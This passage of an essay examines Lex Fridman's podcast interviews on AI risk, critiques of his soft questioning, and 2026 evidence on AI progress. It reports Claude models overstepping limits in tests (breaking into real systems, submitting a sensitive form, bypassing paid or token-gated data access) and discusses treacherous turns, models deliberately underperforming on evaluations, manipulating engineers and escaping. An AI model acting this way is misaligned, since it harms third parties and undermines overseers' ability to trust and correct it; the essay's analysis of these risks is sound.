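Two weeks later, in April 2023, Max Tegmark appeared for the third time. His Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tegmark argued that many people inside the labs wanted to slow down, but no company could do so alone because its competitors would overtake it. He said a public demand for a pause would let them all stop together and agree on safety requirements. He called the competition a "suicide race" because everyone loses if any company's AI gets out of control. He gave human cloning as an example of a profitable technology that scientists had chosen not to pursue.

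Tegmark was more hopeful than Yudkowsky or Yampolskiy about checking a superintelligence's work. He reasoned that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people might run an AI's program only if it came with a proof of safety that a simple, trusted checker could confirm. Yampolskiy later objected that nobody knows how to state and prove such things about the physical world or about what people want. Fridman was far less combative with Tegmark than he would be with Yampolskiy, though he did ask whether it was practical for the labs to pause, which they did not do.

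Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of two earlier guests with well-known books on AI risk. In his 2018 episode, he argued that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, because it then has a reason to let them correct it or switch it off. Fridman later used much the same idea against Yampolskiy, saying that "it's hard to be a dictator full of doubt". Yampolskiy answered that a machine in doubt about whether it had recorded an interview might cover the world in cameras to make sure.

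Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, appeared on the podcast in 2020. Much of the conversation is about whether humans live in a computer simulation, but he also stressed that AI could bring enormous benefits as well as risks. Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough not to, and Yampolskiy distrusts tests because of this idea.

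### The objections in 2026

By late 2026 there was much more evidence about three of Fridman's objections. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that abilities useful for AI research were still improving rapidly but were becoming harder to measure. The trend looks solid, because ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with different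 methods and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fridman could take the regular curve as the gradual progress he had predicted. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) would give him more support. It compares such figures with data on real work at AI companies, using the length of tasks that models finish 80% of the time. One extrapolation from METR's trend put that length at 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. OpenAI's estimate from its own work is about 12 minutes, and Google's is about nine. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reported that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

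Yampolskiy could answer that no one can tell from a curve of task lengths which dangerous ability will come next, and that eightfold growth in a year leaves little time to react. The speed surprised even the *AI 2027* forecasters, who had earlier moved their dates back. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described how much AI was speeding up AI research as "very unexpected". They all now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

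They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Fridman had said that "we" would be able to anticipate the dangers, but for now "we" may mean mainly the AI companies.

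His belief that visible harm brings defenses has some support. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and within about a month it had improved its containment and monitoring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests after a Claude model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

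On September 29, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fridman could call this the awakening he had predicted, and it came before any mass disaster, but he had also predicted regulation, and the accord falls short of that. Yampolskiy could reply that the commitments are voluntary and that the companies kept building more capable models, as he would expect if small accidents work like vaccines.

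Later events have weakened Fridman's claim that AI lacks agency more than his other arguments. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but a system that works around an obstacle to finish its task is already acting as an agent.

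Fridman could still say that he meant a system that has aims of its own and hides them from everybody, which these cases don't show. When Anthropic examined the summer's break-ins, it found models that were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task that people had set. Yampolskiy could accept that description and remain just as worried, because a capable enough system could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal a person gave it.

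## His interviews with AI developers and skeptics of doom, and the charge that he is too soft

Most of the people Fridman has interviewed about AI either build it or doubt that it could kill everyone. The table lists some of them, with each one's view of the risk around the time of the interview. One of them, Guillaume Verdon, is a leading accelerationist, someone who wants the world to develop AI as fast as possible.

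| Guest | Year | Position on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | 2018 | Intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, and fear of AI distracts from real dangers |
| François Chollet, AI researcher | 2019 | A machine won't rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | 2023 | AI is mathematics and code, and has no wishes of its own |
| George Hotz, programmer | 2023 | A few people controlling AI would be worse than everyone having it |
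| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2023 | Open models are safe for now, though superintelligence may need different rules |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI | 2023 | AI is dangerous enough to need public oversight |
| Guillaume Verdon, physicist | 2023 | Slowing AI down, or letting a few institutions control it, is the greater risk |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | 2024 | Language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and later systems can be made safe step by step |
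| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2024 | Losing control of AGI is a real problem but not his top worry |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2024 | Misuse and uncontrolled AI are grave risks that engineers can solve |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | The risk is high, but people will unite to reduce it |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | The chance of doom isn't zero, and nobody can put a precise number on it |
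| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2026 | Talk of doom does more harm than good |

Some of them have changed their views since. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. Chollet said the same year that he expected AGI in about five years, down from ten. Altman told Fridman that governments needed to set rules for AGI, but in 2025 he told the US Senate that requiring official approval before each release would be disastrous. Amodei has grown more worried. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that the risks were getting "closer and closer" while the ability to handle them lagged behind. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he was still optimistic that January, but only if governments and AI leaders took the threats more seriously.

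### The charge and the defense

The usual complaint about Fridman is that he lets powerful guests present themselves as they like. Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge called him a "softball interviewer" in a December 2023 article about Jeff Bezos's rocket company. In March 2024 Ellen Huet of Bloomberg wrote that technology companies increasingly wanted to "go direct", reaching the public without journalists they consider hostile. Their ideal interviewer, she wrote in a passage excerpted by Nieman Lab (2024), offers a platform, perhaps works in the industry, and isn't a journalist. She gave Fridman as the main example, according to Talking Biz News, and Dwarkesh Patel as another.

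In a 2023 Business Insider profile of Fridman, Julia Black quoted the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who said some scientists feared that Fridman was adding to a "cacophony of misinformation". In Current Affairs the same year, Nathan J. Robinson argued that Fridman's neutrality leaves falsehoods and toxic beliefs unchallenged, though he thought Fridman sincerely wanted to understand people. Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong, told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that the show was "glorified PR". She said its flattering treatment attracts famous guests, who attract listeners, who attract more famous guests.

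Much of this criticism is about politics. CJR says Fridman let pass claims such as Benjamin Netanyahu's defense of Israeli settlements, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s statement that the CIA is the world's biggest funder of journalism, and Narendra Modi's praise of a violent Hindu-nationalist movement. These examples show a habit, but they don't establish whether it extends to AI, a subject he knows far better. The loop McHugh describes would apply to AI executives too, since they have less reason to talk to a tough interviewer if they can choose a friendly one.

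Journalists who make this complaint are also competing with Fridman. Richard Edelman, who runs a large public relations firm, quotes one who said that podcasters "don't ask tough questions" and that the two groups compete "for the same eyeballs". Some interviewers are also gentler than Fridman. Axios' *What Davos' CEO interviews signal about the future of media* (2026) reports that the investor Larry Fink asked the audience at Davos in January 2026 to clap again for Musk because the first applause had been too small.

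Fridman's best-known defenders are colleagues. The MIT computational biologist Manolis Kellis told the Boston Globe in 2024 that Fridman listens to learn and isn't pushing an agenda. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel-winning physicist at MIT, told the paper that Fridman works at a "higher intellectual level" than many science journalists. Both have been guests on the show, so they know firsthand how he prepares but aren't neutral. The editor Bhaskar Sunkara, another former guest, told CJR that letting people talk at length reveals how they see the world, and that listeners can judge it for themselves.

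Fridman makes a similar case. He has said that he is not a journalist but "just a fellow human being" trying to understand other people, and he compares himself to the guileless prince in Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. He also thinks people can get their criticism elsewhere. He told Pichai on his podcast that the objective criticism from Google's AI model Gemini is "way better than journalism". Gemini may help a listener who already suspects that an answer is incomplete, but most listeners won't know what to ask.

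### What Pichai said about doom

Fridman's June 2025 interview with Pichai shows both the weakness and the value of his method. Fridman put the probability of doom at about 10% and asked for Pichai's estimate. Pichai gave no number. He said that a company can achieve almost anything if it aligns everyone's incentives, but that organizing all of humanity this way is very hard. Still, he thought that if the probability of doom were really high, everyone would at some point unite to lower it. He was therefore optimistic, although he said "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

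The published transcript contains two versions of that last remark, because Fridman also used it as a clip at the start of the episode. In the clip's version, Pichai says he is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He seems to have abandoned a sentence after "that doesn't mean" and started a new one, because he then says "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and that "but" makes sense only if he has just admitted that the risk is high.

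Pichai's argument has an obvious gap. If the risk is already pretty high, people should already be uniting against it, and he had just explained why they find that hard. They might also recognize the danger too late, a possibility Fridman had discussed with Yampolskiy a year earlier. An interviewer could have asked what Google would do differently if Pichai was wrong, or whether it would ever delay a model for this reason. Fridman instead called the answer "really, really, well put", agreed that people pull together when a threat becomes concrete, and moved on to the dangers of a world without AI. The exchange lasted just over three minutes. Elsewhere in the interview, he thanked Pichai for a long list of Google products and mocked the articles that had said Pichai should resign.

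The remark still made news. The head of one of the world's largest AI developers had called the risk of catastrophe high, and he might have been more careful with a reporter he distrusted. Fridman put the remark in the first two minutes of the episode, but he left it to others to ask about its implications.

### Altman, Amodei and LeCun

Fridman's second interview with Altman, in March 2024, came four months after OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within five days. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, they spent more than 20 minutes on the crisis. Fridman asked how carefully the board had deliberated, whether it had too much power, and how OpenAI had chosen its new members. Altman said the old board had answered to nobody but itself. But Fridman didn't ask the most important question, which was about the board's stated reason for firing Altman, that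 he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, told another podcast that he had withheld information from the board for years, and that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Fridman did better more than an hour later, when he said that whoever builds AGI first will have a lot of power and asked whether Altman trusted himself with it. Altman answered that no single person should control AGI or OpenAI, and that governments needed to set rules. He then admitted that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure and said it made it harder to look Fridman in the eye and claim that the board could simply remove him. Few chief executives say such a thing about their own company, and Altman said it to an interviewer he had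 no reason to fear. Fridman thanked him and suggested a kinder reading, that employees and the public had balanced the board's power, but didn't ask what would restrain Altman the next time.

Fridman then asked whether Altman was afraid of losing control of the AGI itself. Altman said it wasn't his top worry, though he answered "for sure" when Fridman asked whether he could be surprised. When Fridman brought up an AI that escapes onto the internet, Altman called this a "theatrical risk". He argued that many safety researchers had become stuck on it without making much progress, and that it had crowded other serious risks out of the discussion. Fridman next asked why Altman doesn't use capital letters in his tweets, when he could have asked how likely an escape was or what OpenAI would accept as evidence of one.

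Fridman's technical knowledge helped him more in his November 2024 interview with Amodei. The central puzzle about Anthropic is why a company that considers AI dangerous builds it, and Amodei gave much of his answer when Fridman asked what it takes to "win" against the other AI companies. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and rivals copy it so as not to look irresponsible. His example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic had worked on it for three or four years without any commercial use, and other companies then set up their own teams. Once rivals copy a practice, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find something new.

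Amodei's race-to-the-top argument explains how a safety-minded company might improve its rivals, but the company's strong models may also push those rivals to move faster. In the same interview, Amodei expected companies to try to build $100 billion computing clusters by 2027. He also said that more powerful Anthropic models were certain to come, or else the company would have "deeply failed". Fridman answered the race-to-the-top argument by praising interpretability and the beauty of neural networks, and didn't ask whether the race was speeding up.

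He asked much better questions about Anthropic's safety policy. Amodei said his two main worries were misuse and models that might not do what people want when working with little supervision. On misuse, he argued that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a huge scale, and that AI could supply the skill to anyone with the wish. Anthropic therefore tested each new model for dangerous abilities and applied stricter safeguards if it crossed a threshold. Amodei said he wouldn't be surprised if a model reached the next threshold, ASL-3, in 2025. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards that May.

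Fridman asked Amodei how hard it would be to respond once a model passed a threshold. Amodei said at the level after ASL-3, models might deliberately do badly on the tests, so researchers would need to look inside them instead of trusting their answers. Fridman noted that this would work only if the model couldn't learn the inspection methods, and Amodei agreed that the inspection had to stay separate from training. Fridman pointed out that a persuasive model could also manipulate the company's own engineers. He warned that Claude could do a lot of damage once it could operate a computer. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The episode also includes long conversations with Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, and Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research.

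When LeCun appeared in March 2024, Fridman asked him to explain what "AI doomers" believe and why they are wrong, which made the question easy for him. LeCun didn't expect language models to lead to superintelligence, mainly because he thought text contains too little information about the physical world. A large model at the time trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. He also thought that superintelligence would develop gradually, so engineers could add safeguards as they went, and that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and isn't part of intelligence.

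The first of these arguments is little reassurance about AI in general, because LeCun himself was working on designs meant to overcome the limits of language models. By late 2026, language models were also doing long software tasks on their own, and a system doesn't need to understand the physical world to do damage through a computer. His point about the urge to dominate doesn't address the self-preservation argument that Fridman had discussed with Tegmark in 2018. Fridman often carries one guest's argument to the next, as he did three months later when he put LeCun's case for open research to Yampolskiy. People who listen to both episodes therefore hear the arguments tested more than people who listen to only one.

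Fridman pressed Yampolskiy about catastrophe much harder than he pressed Pichai or Altman. Part of the difference is reasonable, since someone who claims that doom is almost certain has more to prove than someone who calls the risk uncertain. Fridman was also gentle with Tegmark, who wanted a pause, so he isn't tough on everyone who worries. But Pichai and Altman, unlike Yampolskiy, decide what AI companies build. The charge of softness is fair on corporate responsibility but much weaker on technical matters, where he often asks good follow-up questions.

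### Audience and influence

Fridman has a very large audience for interviews of this length. His YouTube channel had about 3.6 million subscribers in early 2024, and about 4.9 million subscribers and 855 million views by late 2026. Harris (2024), in *The "Great Men" Theory of Podcasting*, reported that Apple and Spotify ranked his show as the most popular technology podcast. Edelman puts the audience at almost 3.5 million viewers or listeners a month, and quotes a public relations executive who recommends Fridman to clients who want to reach engineers and "tech intellectuals". If the executive is right about who listens, the audience includes many people who build AI or may do so later.

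Reporters also draw on his interviews, usually for one striking sentence, such as Pichai's remark about the risk. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) used Verdon's interview in an article about Musk, Bezos and their space companies, because Verdon had said "I'm for billionaires" and compared their wealth to votes. In March 2026, Fridman asked Huang how long it would take for an AI to start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said that it could happen now and that he thought AGI had been achieved, which made the headlines. He then took back much of this by adding that there was no chance of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia.

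There seems to be no survey or experiment on whether Fridman's interviews change what people think about AI, and the size of his audience doesn't measure persuasion. Someone counted as a viewer may have watched only a few minutes of a three-hour conversation, and people who choose such a show may already have been enthusiastic about AI. To find out, researchers could ask people for their p(doom), randomly assign some of them to hear the interview with Pichai or Yampolskiy, and ask everyone again a few weeks later.
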